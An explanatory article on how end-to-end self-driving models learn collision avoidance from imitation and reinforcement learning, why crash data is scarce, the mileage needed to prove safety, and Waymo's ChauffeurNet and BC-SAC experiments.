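# How self-driving systems learn to avoid accidents from driving data, and how much data this takes

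## How a driving model learns, and where accidents enter its training

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human at the controls. Several times a second, its software uses data from cameras and other sensors to plan a path for the next few seconds. Conventional systems divide this work among modules that detect objects, predict how they will move and plan a path, and engineers write many of the rules that connect them. A driving model instead learns the task from data. It is a neural network that takes in camera images or a description of the scene and outputs the vehicle's planned path, or its steering and speed. An end-to-end model is a driving model trained as one network, from sensor input to planned path.

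The idea goes back to ALVINN, a small network that Dean Pomerleau built in the 1980s. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes how it predicted the steering-wheel angle from camera and radar images and kept a test vehicle in its lane on public roads. Driving models are far larger now, but they still learn mainly from recordings of people driving. Accidents are very rare in those recordings, yet the cars are supposed to have fewer accidents than people do.

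### Copying the recorded driver

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats driving as a prediction task. Engineers cut the recordings into N moments. Each moment pairs an observation o (camera images, speed, the route ahead) with the action a that the human took. The model assigns a probability p(a | o) to every possible action, and training adjusts the network so as to maximise the average log-probability of the recorded human actions:

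(1/N) × Σ log p(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Many driving models output a path instead of probabilities. Training then minimises the distance between the predicted path and the recorded one, as the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes.

No term in either formula depends on whether the car hits anything. Suppose the recorded driver passed a parked lorry with 0.8 metres to spare, and the model's path is 0.9 metres to one side of the driver's. The car passes with 1.7 metres to spare if the error is away from the lorry and scrapes the lorry if the error is towards it, but the squared error is 0.81 in both cases. The model learns to keep clear of lorries only because the drivers in the recordings did, so it learns to avoid accidents only in roughly the situations the recordings cover.

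Averaging makes this worse because each moment carries the same weight, so hours of steady driving dominate the average. Tampuu and colleagues warn that a model may become less accurate in rare, difficult situations as it learns to copy common ones more precisely, and that more data can then make it generalise worse. A model can also rely on the wrong cue, a problem that *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls causal confusion. For example, a car that is standing still in one frame is nearly always standing still in the next, so a model can predict the recorded action well from the car's own speed while ignoring the traffic light.

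### How small errors grow

Recordings of a human driver show the situations that the human's driving led to. Once the model drives, what it sees next depends on its own errors. For example, a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on either side. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the model makes a heading error of one degree, the car drifts sideways by 0.35 metres each second and reaches the lane marking in 2.3 seconds.

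One accurate correction would bring the car back to the centre of its lane. But people correct such drifts early, so the recordings hold few moments in which the car is half a metre off centre and pointing outwards, as this car is after a second and a half. The model has to extrapolate from dissimilar examples, so its next prediction is likely to be worse than usual, which takes the car further out. Small errors take the model into situations missing from its training data, a mismatch researchers call covariate shift.

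A driving model can also get into more dangerous situations than its training data contains. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) examined this in SimLingo, an end-to-end model, by measuring time to collision. This is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed. When SimLingo drove in simulation, it encountered much shorter times to collision than its training data contained. Collisions accounted for roughly 80% of its failures.

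*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly a model's mistakes can add up over a drive. Let ε be the probability that the model errs in a situation taken from the expert's own driving, and T the number of decisions in a drive. If mistakes didn't affect later decisions, we would expect Tε mistakes per drive. But a single mistake can put the car in a situation the recordings don't cover, and every later decision may then be wrong too. There are T chances for a first mistake, each with probability ε, and each can lead to as many as T wrong decisions, so the expected total can grow like T²ε.

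A follow-up paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cites an example from Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes can be calculated exactly. The task is to predict a sequence in which each output depends on the one before, so an error persists until another error cancels it. If the chance of a new error at each decision (ε) is one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes over 100 decisions is 4.7, compared with 0.1 if errors did not carry over. Over 200 decisions it is 17.7, compared with 0.2, so doubling the length of the sequence nearly quadruples the expected mistakes.

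Quadratic growth is a worst case for one kind of analysis, and later theory has found both better and worse results. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the log-probability objective above can reduce the growth to linear. Their proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the model can represent the expert exactly. The second assumption is doubtful for cars, since a human driver sees and hears things that the cameras miss. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied actions that vary smoothly, such as steering. They showed that if the expert and the model are both smooth and deterministic, errors during execution can be exponentially larger than errors on the expert's data, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. They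 also found remedies, including more varied demonstrations and models that commit to several actions at once.

Learning is also harder when the recordings contain the drivers' own mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that the number of recordings needed to match a mistake-free expert can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. This exponential growth disappears if the learner can consult the expert about situations the learner itself has reached. Their experiments were on arithmetic and language tasks, so how much drivers' mistakes increase the data needed for driving is an open question.

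### Labelling the model's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell had proposed exactly that in 2010, under the name DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"). It works in rounds:

1. Train a model on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert state, for each of those situations, the right action.
4. Add the new pairs to the dataset, retrain on everything, and repeat.

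The dataset gradually fills with the model's typical errors, each paired with a correction. DAgger was tested in a kart-racing game where the kart can fall off a track floating in space. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap (about 1,000 examples) per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds.

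Ross and colleagues proved that the extra penalty under DAgger grows like uTε instead of T²ε, where ε is the error on the pooled data and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the growth is linear in T. In the worst case, u grows with T and DAgger loses its advantage over behaviour cloning. The proof also requires many rounds and a mathematical condition on the loss that deep networks do not generally meet.

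For accidents, the most important condition is the one on u, which requires that an expert could take over after a single mistake and recover with little harm. This holds for a car half a metre off centre on an empty road, but it may not hold for a car that has just pulled out in front of a lorry, when an expert's label comes too late to be of use. DAgger therefore works best for correcting drift and helps less when a single decision determines the outcome.

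### Reward in place of a recorded action

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from a score instead of a recorded action. It drives, usually in a simulator, and a formula scores what happens. This score, called the reward, might add a point for every ten metres of progress and subtract 50 for touching another vehicle. Training makes actions that lead to a high total reward more likely and other actions less likely. The goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards over the drive, typically with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

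The objective can now penalise collisions directly, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty. With the numbers just given, a risky overtaking manoeuvre that gains 20 metres earns two points, so it raises the average score whenever the chance of a collision is below 4%. That is too much risk to accept, but a much larger penalty can produce a car that hardly moves. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) list the difficulty of combining safety, comfort, progress and legal compliance in one number among the main obstacles. They also point out that training often takes millions of interactions, and that skills learned in a simulator may not carry over to real roads. Training on real roads is not an option, because the car would have to crash to learn about collisions.

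Most developers therefore combine the two. Imitation teaches the model ordinary driving skills, and a second, shorter stage called post-training corrects it. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on NVIDIA's AlpaSim driving challenge, describes a model trained in this order. The model first learned to copy recorded driving, with some extra training on safety labels generated by a simulator. It then practised in a simulator that renders reconstructions of real scenes, where colliding or leaving the road incurred a penalty and immediately ended the attempt.

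### Tests with and without the model at the wheel

An open-loop test compares a model's predicted path with the recorded human path, without letting the model drive. It is easy to run, but it cannot detect covariate shift, because every prediction starts from the human's recorded position. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, in simulation or on the road, so its actions change what happens next.

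In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several published models through both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, goes beyond measuring a planned path's distance from the human path and also checks the plan for collisions and for leaving the road, but the model never has to continue driving from where its plan leads. The closed-loop test had 433 reconstructed scenes, and a model failed a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or strayed four metres from the route. A model called DrivoR scored 93.7 out of 100 on NAVSIM and failed 217 of the scenes. The paper's own model scored lower on NAVSIM, at 88.5, but failed only about 35 scenes.

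The comparison is not quite fair, because Gao and colleagues trained their model on scenes from the same collection and tuned it on this test, while DrivoR was tested without any training or tuning on those scenes. But their model also came third on the challenge's private test, so tuning doesn't explain all of the gain. A version of the model trained only on human recordings failed 91 scenes. Most of the improvement over that version came from a method derived from DAgger, in which a program with access to the map computed a path back to the route from wherever the model had strayed.

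In the same exam, some of the accident avoidance came from a hand-written rule, not from learning. The team had left speed largely to this rule, which limits the car's speed according to the vehicle in front. When they switched the limit off, the number of scenes in which the model was at fault for hitting something ahead rose from about 15 to 76.

### An accident as example, penalty or practice

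Researchers use "accident" for very different events. In a near-crash, only a sudden manoeuvre or a small margin prevented a collision. A police-reported crash is one for which the police filed a report, which leaves out many minor scrapes. A fatal crash is one in which somebody dies, usually within 30 days. Safety-critical events are crashes, near-crashes and situations that would become either one unless somebody reacted. Near-crashes have a particular advantage for training because the recording contains an evasive action that worked.

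A crash recording shows what went wrong, but not what would have prevented it. Braking a second earlier or steering left might have been enough, or perhaps nothing would have helped by then. If the recording is labelled with the moment of impact and the vehicles involved, a network can learn from it what danger looks like. But behaviour cloning on the same recording would teach the model to crash. Some methods instead use the bad path as one to avoid. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) does this with unsafe paths close to the expert's, and also keeps the original imitation objective. This makes sense because a bad path rules out one option without showing which of the others is right.

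Penalizing a model for its own actions requires no recorded crashes, but it does require a place where the model can crash harmlessly. The penalty also registers that a collision happened without identifying which earlier decision led to it. Fixed rules also miss much of the interaction between road users. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) tested predefined collision-avoidance objectives in five kinds of difficult scene. They did well where oncoming traffic moved predictably and brought limited improvement elsewhere, with success rates between 41% and 84%. A reward can also account for danger without an explicit penalty. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) set the collision penalty to zero and kept only a reward based on a vision-language model's reading of the scene. Its model still had the lowest rate of the most serious collisions among the methods compared, although some rivals matched or beat it at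 reaching the destination.

An accident can also be turned into a situation that the model practises many times, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. This supplies the rare moments that ordinary recordings lack, but the model can learn from them only if an expert labels the right action or a reward scores the outcome. Other road users may also not respond to the model. In the test that Gao and colleagues used, they repeat their recorded movements, so a driver behind does not react when the model's car brakes. Practice scenes also don't show how often each danger occurs on real roads, so a model trained with a pedestrian behind every van may well learn to stop for vans.

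## Why millions of miles contain few accidents to learn from

Proving that accidents have become rarer takes far more driving than recording one accident does. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, gives the best-known figures for this proof, which run into billions of miles. These figures don't measure how much data a driving model needs to learn from accidents, though people can easily mistake them for that.

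### Proving that deaths are rare

Kalra and Paddock began with the best possible case, in which a fleet has driven n miles and nobody has died. Let p be the true chance of a death per mile. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

A clean record becomes less likely as p rises. It rules out a given rate with 95% confidence if it would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring at that rate. Setting e^(−np) to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 3.0, so a clean record over n miles puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the death rate.

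In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. At the 2013 rate, 3.0 deaths would be expected over that distance, and the chance of having none would be about 5%. RAND's "Driving to Safety" gives the same mileage. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

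Even a safe fleet could easily fail a test that requires driving 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so an equally safe fleet would pass only 5% of the time. A fleet twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time.

Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate. When deaths occur independently, the number over a long distance typically varies by about its own square root. With x deaths, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the total. A 20% margin therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, and the fleet must drive 96/p miles to reach that many. At the 2013 rate this is 8.8 billion miles, which matches the report's figure and would take the hundred cars about 400 years.

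A fleet may instead want to show that it is safer than human drivers. If h is the human death rate and r the fleet's true rate, the miles required are

n = r × (2.49 / (h − r))²

The factor of 2.49 corresponds to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate needs to drive 11 billion miles to show that it is safer. If its rate is only 5% lower, the difference between the two rates in the denominator is a quarter as large, and the fleet needs 215 billion miles.

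Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles, as Kalra and Paddock's results show:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
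| Show that the rate is 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of this kind for relying on the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't apply to the 275 million mile figure, which was calculated without the bell curve. It barely affects the 8.8 billion mile figure, because an exact 95% interval around 96 deaths is about 78 to 117, close to the 77 to 115 that the bell curve gives.

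But the criticism is right about large improvements. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula above gives 177 million miles. That must be too low, because even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive 275 million miles to show that it beats the human rate. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

The safety of human drivers also changes from year to year. Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known and fixed, and warned that this made their results optimistic. According to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, the rate was 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 and is projected at 1.10 for 2025. This 20% fall means that a fleet 20% safer than the human drivers of 2021 would be no safer than those of 2025. The two main results barely change with the 2025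 rate, because it is close to the 2013 rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A fleet would need to drive 272 million miles without a death, or 8.7 billion miles to measure its death rate to within 20%.

### The accidents in 5.6 million miles

At 2024 US crash rates, 5.6 million miles of driving would include about 10.5 police-reported crashes and 0.06 fatal ones. That mileage is about the size of a dataset that the robotaxi company Waymo has used for training. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 6,180,241 police-reported crashes and 36,297 fatal crashes over 3.294 trillion miles, or 1.88 police-reported crashes per million miles and one fatal crash per 91 million miles.

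These figures are too low for a car that records its own driving, because the national total counts a collision between two cars as one crash, and either car could have been the one with the cameras. The relevant rate is therefore the number of vehicles that crash per mile. The National Safety Council (NSC), an American non-profit organisation, lists 10,945,000 vehicles in police-reported crashes in 2024 and 55,620 in fatal ones. On that basis, the dataset would hold about 19 police-reported crashes and have about a one in eleven chance of holding at least one fatal crash.

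The estimate assumes that the recording cars have the same mix of roads, speeds, weather and drivers as the whole country, and that the developer keeps every mile. A company that records mostly in cities, with trained drivers, could get a very different number. The NSC estimates that 23.3 million vehicles were in crashes, counting unreported ones, which would mean about 40 for the dataset.

Even 40 crashes would cover few kinds of accident. According to NHTSA's overview, 78,715 pedestrians were killed or injured in 2024. At that rate per mile driven, the expected number in a dataset of 5.6 million miles is about 0.13, so the dataset would most likely contain no example of a car injuring a pedestrian. The dangerous part of each recording is also short. If it covers a tenth of a mile, the dangerous parts of the 19 police-reported crashes total less than two miles out of 5.6 million.

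A fleet would have to drive 59 million miles, on average, to record one fatal crash. To have a 95% chance of recording at least one, it would have to drive three times that distance, by the same arithmetic that gave the 3/n limit.

### Why rare events are hard to learn from

A developer could collect more crashes by driving further, but they would still be a tiny share of the data. Liu and Feng (2022) argued in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that this small share itself makes learning harder.

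Training changes a network's parameters in small steps. The gradient gives the direction and relative size of the change to each parameter that would most improve the average score. Training can't calculate the gradient over all possible driving, so it estimates it from a sample of examples. When nearly all the examples have nothing to do with safety, their random variation can hide the effect of the few that do.

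Suppose one sample in a million is safety-critical, and each of these samples pushes a parameter up by one unit. Each ordinary sample pushes it up or down by one unit at random, so these pushes average out to zero in the long run. The true average push over all samples is one millionth of a unit. The random error in an average over n samples is about 1/√n, so reducing the error to a fifth of the true value takes 25 trillion samples.

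Now suppose the developer counts every ordinary sample as zero. The average push stays the same, and the only remaining error comes from chance variation in the number of safety-critical samples. Reducing the error to one fifth now takes 25 safety-critical samples, the average number in 25 million samples. The filter has reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of a million.

Liu and Feng proved a general version of this. Let ρ be the share of safety-critical samples, σ₁² the variance of the gradient across all samples, and σ₂² the variance once ordinary samples count as zero. Then

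σ₁² ≥ σ₂² / ρ

When ρ is one in a million, ignoring the ordinary samples cuts the variance by a factor of at least a million. For comparison, most studies of unbalanced image data deal with ratios of about a hundred to one, according to the paper.

The proof depends on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy together in imitation learning. The first is that ordinary samples contribute nothing on average, which is plausible once a model has learned ordinary driving but not while it is still learning to stay in its lane. The second is that safety-critical samples have gradients of the same typical size as the rest. Liu and Feng justify this by pointing to the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. Later, a model that handles ordinary traffic well will probably have small gradients on ordinary samples and large ones on crashes, which reduces the advantage of filtering.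 The factor of a million is best read as an illustration of how bad the problem can get.

Filtering also doesn't produce any crashes. In the example, somebody still has to collect 25 million samples, on the road or in simulation, and recognise the 25 that matter. Liu and Feng regard recognising them as the hard part, since much of the recording before a crash may be ordinary driving.

None of this sets a minimum mileage for learning. The number of examples a model needs depends on how well it can apply what it learns in one situation to others. Liu and Feng point out that human learners usually have less than 100 hours of training, and suggest that future systems might likewise learn to handle rare dangers from ordinary driving. A model could in principle learn to avoid a certain kind of collision from a few dozen good examples, but its developer would still need billions of miles of driving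 to prove that deaths had fallen.

### Dense reinforcement learning

A year later, the same two researchers and their colleagues applied filtering in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a drive is a long chain of states, each describing the traffic at one moment, and the reward for the outcome affects the training of every action along the way. If a drive has 1,000 states and danger arises in four of them, the reward also affects the training of 996 actions that hardly influenced the outcome.

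Dense reinforcement learning removes the states that carry no safety information and connects the remaining critical states in order. A drive of 1,000 states, four of them critical, becomes a chain of four. Training then links the outcome only to the actions that could have changed it, so each drive adds less noise.

The method trained the traffic around a self-driving car, rather than training the car itself to avoid accidents. Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, explains that the training data for these background vehicles left out the long periods when everyone behaves as expected and kept dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light. The background vehicles learned to create such moments for the car under test. Feng and colleagues reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in simulated traffic with ordinary behaviour.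 They also tried the method with a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add the simulated traffic.

A simulation full of reckless drivers exaggerates the crash rate unless the tester corrects for it. The standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each crash by the probability of its circumstances on real roads divided by their probability in the simulation. If a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 encounters on real roads and once in 100 in the simulation, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) used a version of this method for cars cutting in, which was roughly 10,000 times faster than drawing situations at random.

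These speed-ups reduce the driving needed to measure a crash rate, but they don't show that a driving model can learn to avoid crashes from a thousandth of the data, because the car under test wasn't learning. If the same factors applied to the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for measuring a death rate, 88,000 to 8.8 million simulated miles would be enough. The accuracy of the result would still depend on how realistic the simulated drivers were. Liu and Feng warn that small errors in modelling dangerous behaviour can matter a great deal, and real recordings contain little of that behaviour to check the model against.

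### Near-crashes in place of crashes

Near-crashes happen more often than crashes. Much of what researchers know about them comes from naturalistic driving studies, which record volunteers' everyday driving with cameras and sensors in their own cars. Virginia Tech's 100-Car Study, done in the Washington area in the early 2000s, recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes in about two million miles. At those rates, 5.6 million miles would contain about 2,100 near-crashes and 190 crashes, most of them too minor for a police report. The later SHRP 2 study recorded more than 3,000 drivers in six states in the same way.

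Whether near-crashes can replace crashes depends partly on whether the two have the same causes. Virginia Tech's analysts compared them in the 100-Car data and found no evidence that the causes differed. The numbers of crashes and near-crashes were also strongly related. But using near-crashes to estimate how much a factor raises the risk of a crash biased the estimates, so near-crashes were useful mainly where there were too few crashes to analyse.

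The results describe human drivers, and a driving model may fail in other ways. People who follow too closely have many near-crashes before they hit anything, so their near-crashes are a warning. A model that keeps a generous distance but fails to detect a certain kind of trailer might have no near-crashes before it drives into one. A developer who wants to measure a model's safety by its near-crashes would therefore still need data on that model's crashes to establish how the two are related.

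Using minor crashes to predict deaths is similarly difficult. Minor crashes are much easier to count, since the United States had 170 police-reported crashes for every fatal one in 2024. But NHTSA attributes 30% of that year's deaths to alcohol-impaired driving and 29% to speeding-related crashes, with some overlap between the two. A self-driving car that replaces drunk drivers and stays within the speed limit could reduce deaths proportionally more than minor crashes. If it brakes late for stationary vehicles on motorways, it could reduce minor crashes more than deaths.

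The case for using near-crashes is stronger in training than in predicting the crash rate, because in training they only have to show the model something useful about danger. Liu and Feng argue that a model trained to lower its crash rate needs both crashes and near-crashes, because it learns from penalties for crashes and rewards for successful escapes.

Near-crash data still leaves out the most dangerous situations, those in which the last-second manoeuvre came too late. A model that copies the drivers in near-crashes learns to brake hard when a car pulls out. It may not learn to slow down earlier, which would have prevented the near-crash and might be the only way to avoid a collision when the car pulls out at a shorter distance.

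## Adding a collision penalty to imitation: two Waymo experiments

Developers can penalize collisions in the training objective without using any recorded crashes. Waymo researchers published two experiments of this kind, in 2018 and 2022. Both were based on imitating human drivers, with added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The models are old, but the teams tested many of the components separately, so the results give some idea of which ones helped.

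### Mistakes drawn onto recorded drives

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a driving model on about 60 days of continuous driving by human experts, after removing motorway driving and long periods at a standstill. The dataset contained no collisions. It had roughly 26 million examples, one for every fifth of a second, and would cover 36,000 miles at an average of 25 miles per hour.

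ChauffeurNet relies on separate software for perception and control, so it is not an end-to-end model. The perception software detects the other road users, and the network receives a drawing of the scene from above, 80 metres square. The drawing shows the lanes, traffic lights, speed limits and route, with the other road users as boxes. The network outputs ten points for the car to pass through over the next two seconds, and conventional software turns these into steering and speed. A drawing is useful partly because it is easy to alter. Moving the car half a metre to the left only requires changing coordinates, whereas altering camera images to match would be much harder.

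The drawing also shows the car's own path over the previous eight seconds. A model could learn from this path to stop at a stop sign only when the car is already slowing down, an error called causal confusion. The team removed the past path from half of the examples so that the model had to use other cues.

Even so, behaviour cloning on this data was not enough. On a narrow street with a parked vehicle, the model would get stuck behind the vehicle or hit it when there was room to steer around. Bansal and colleagues therefore created artificial mistakes:

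1. Take a recorded stretch of driving and keep its start and end.
2. Move the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, and turn the car by up to 60 degrees.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the start, the new midpoint and the end.
4. Discard curves that are too sharp to be practical.

In the altered example, the car's recent path leads away from the middle of the lane, and the path the model learns to copy leads back. Training on such recoveries helps against covariate shift. Unlike DAgger, this method needs no expert to supply them, but the deviations are random and may not resemble the model's own mistakes. The team gave altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the model wouldn't learn to swerve.

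Some altered paths run into other vehicles or over the kerb. Bansal and colleagues kept these paths because the penalties would have no effect without them.

### Penalties for overlapping with other road users

For each of the ten future moments, the network also outputs a map of the scene divided into 20-centimetre squares. The map gives the probability B that the car will cover each square. A second map, Obj, has a one wherever another road user is at that moment and a zero everywhere else. The collision loss is the average product of the two maps over all N squares:

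(1/N) × Σ B(x, y) × Obj(x, y)

Suppose the model predicts a 90% probability that the car will cover each of 50 squares occupied by a parked van, a total area of two square metres. Those squares add 45 to the sum. If the planned path shifts so that the probability falls to 10%, they add only 5. Training can calculate how each parameter affects the overlap, so it can reduce the overlap directly, without the trial and error of reinforcement learning. The off-road loss works the same way, but its second map marks everything that isn't road.

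The collision loss soon stops having any effect when the model trains on unaltered recordings. The human's path never overlaps with another vehicle, so the loss is close to zero once the model can roughly copy that path. If the path is altered so that it runs through a parked car, the loss continues to have an effect throughout training.

Copying such a path through the parked car lowers the imitation loss but raises the collision loss. The team therefore dropped the imitation loss from a random half of the examples. In those examples the model still had to stay within the strip of road that the target path covered, but it no longer had to match the path's timing, so braking before the parked car, for instance, would not count as a failure to imitate.

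### What each ingredient changed

The team compared five versions of the model in simulation. The simplest used only behaviour cloning. The second added the altered paths, and the third also added the penalties. The other two kept both additions but reduced the influence of imitation, either by halving its weight in every example or by dropping it from a random half of the examples.

All five versions did well at stop signs and red lights and at keeping to their lane. The harder tests had 20 variations each. In one, the car had to pass a parked vehicle, at four locations and five starting speeds. The final version, which dropped imitation, hit the vehicle in 10% of the variations, and the other four hit it in about half. Adding altered paths and penalties therefore made little difference in this test while imitation kept its full weight. The 10% may overstate the final version's faults, because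 the car may not have had enough time to steer around the vehicle at the highest speeds.

The altered paths had a clearer effect on drift. When the car started off-centre before a bend, behaviour cloning never recovered. Every version trained on altered paths recovered in the slower half of the variations, and the two with less imitation recovered in all of them. Behind a slow car, halving the weight of imitation worked better than dropping it. The version that dropped imitation tried to pass the slow car in the two fastest approaches and grazed the edge of the road.

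Bansal and colleagues concluded from the parked-car test that dropping imitation was more effective than giving it less weight. This is odd because the two methods have the same objective on average. For instance, dropping the imitation loss from a random half of the examples has the same average effect on the objective as halving its weight in all of them. The difference must come from the randomness that dropping adds to training, or from chance in a test of 20 closely related variations. The evidence for sometimes prioritizing the penalties over imitation is stronger than the evidence for doing so by dropping imitation.

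The experiment also showed early on that open-loop tests can be misleading. On 10,000 recorded examples, behaviour cloning predicted the human's path more accurately than the final version did, but it drove much worse. The final version later drove a real car through turns and stop signs. Its developers still thought it was not fully competitive with conventional planning software, and that rare and highly interactive situations would require exploration in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

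### Imitation and reinforcement learning together

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) added a collision penalty to imitation, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They cut the recordings into ten-second segments and used 6.4 million of them for training. At 2024 US rates, a car would average about 0.3 police-reported crashes in 100,000 miles.

Their method, BC-SAC, trains the model to maximise a combined objective:

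E_sim[Σ γᵗ Rₜ] + λ × E_rec[log p(a | o)]

The left-hand term is the expected total reward when the model drives in simulation. Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ = 0.92 makes later rewards count for less. The right-hand term is the behaviour cloning objective, averaged over the recordings, and λ sets its weight. Both terms guide the model in situations that the recordings cover well, but the reward has more influence in unfamiliar situations, where the recorded actions offer little guidance.

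Because imitation already teaches the model how people drive, the reward doesn't have to define good driving. It only penalises the car for being too close to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. The collision part is

min(d − 1, 0)

where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. The penalty is zero at any distance above a metre, 0.4 at 60 centimetres and 1 at contact. The road-edge part also begins one metre inside the edge, and it reaches its maximum of 2 when the car is a metre beyond it.

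### Why a graded penalty worked better than a yes/no penalty

Lu and colleagues also tried a yes/no penalty, which subtracts a point for a collision or for leaving the road and is otherwise zero. The graded penalty led to fewer of these failures. They did not explain why, but it is probably because the graded penalty supplies information much more often.

Suppose the model passes three parked cars at distances of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1 metres. A yes/no penalty gives all three passes the same score, so the model can't learn from them that the last was nearly a collision. The graded penalty scores them 0, −0.5 and −0.9, so the model can learn from every close pass, and these are much more common than collisions.

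Timing probably matters as well. With γ at 0.92, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 8%. If a step lasts a fifteenth of a second, as in the recordings, a collision two seconds away counts only about 8% as much as an immediate one. A graded penalty begins before contact, so it comes sooner after the decision that caused the danger.

However, the penalty also applies to some good driving. A driver who passes a parked lorry with 0.8 metres to spare loses 0.2 points at every step alongside it, even if the street is too narrow to leave more room. Imitation partly counteracts this, because the recordings show people leaving gaps this small.

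### Finding the difficult segments

Most ten-second segments of driving contain no danger, so Lu and colleagues used a classifier to find the difficult ones. It predicts whether an existing Waymo planner would have a collision or a near miss if it drove through the segment in simulation. They trained it on 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative examples labelled by people, then ranked a separate set of four million segments by the classifier's scores. They made one training set from the hardest 10% (400,000 segments) and another from the hardest 1% (40,000).

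The 5,600 positive examples are the closest thing to accident data in the experiment. At ten seconds each, they total less than 16 hours. They reflect what was difficult for an existing planner, which may differ from what is difficult for the new model. The same classifier also chose the hard segments for testing, so the "hardest" segments in the results are the ones it predicted to be hardest.

Training on selected hard segments helped every method. On the hardest 1% of test segments, behaviour cloning failed in 9.74% after training on all 6.4 million segments, but in 5.79% after training on the hardest 10%, with a sixteenth as many segments. The combined method's failure rate fell from 3.72% to 2.59%. With 40,000 training segments, its failure rate was 3.61%, about the same as with all 6.4 million, but its progress along the route was much worse. Behaviour cloning failed in 7.66% with 40,000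 segments.

A small number of well-chosen segments can therefore teach a model as much about difficult situations as a very large unselected set. But finding those segments still required recording the four million they were chosen from.

### Fewer failures in hard segments, at a cost elsewhere

Lu and colleagues compared the combined method with behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning alone and MGAIL, a closed-loop form of imitation. MGAIL lets the model drive in simulation and trains it to make its driving resemble the recordings as a whole. A segment counts as a failure if the car collides or leaves the road at any point. Route progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver over the whole test set. These are the results after training on the hardest 10%:

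| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, whole test set | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The hardest 1% contained about 1,200 test segments, so MGAIL failed in about 51 of them and the combined method in about 31, a reduction of 38%. Reinforcement learning alone did almost as well as MGAIL in hard segments but was the worst method overall. It also swerved more and accelerated more abruptly than people do.

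On the whole test set, the combined method failed more often than MGAIL, but the gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it could be chance. The gap was wider after training on all segments, when the combined method failed 3.35% of the time and MGAIL 2.48%. The combined method is probably a little worse in ordinary traffic, which makes up nearly all driving.

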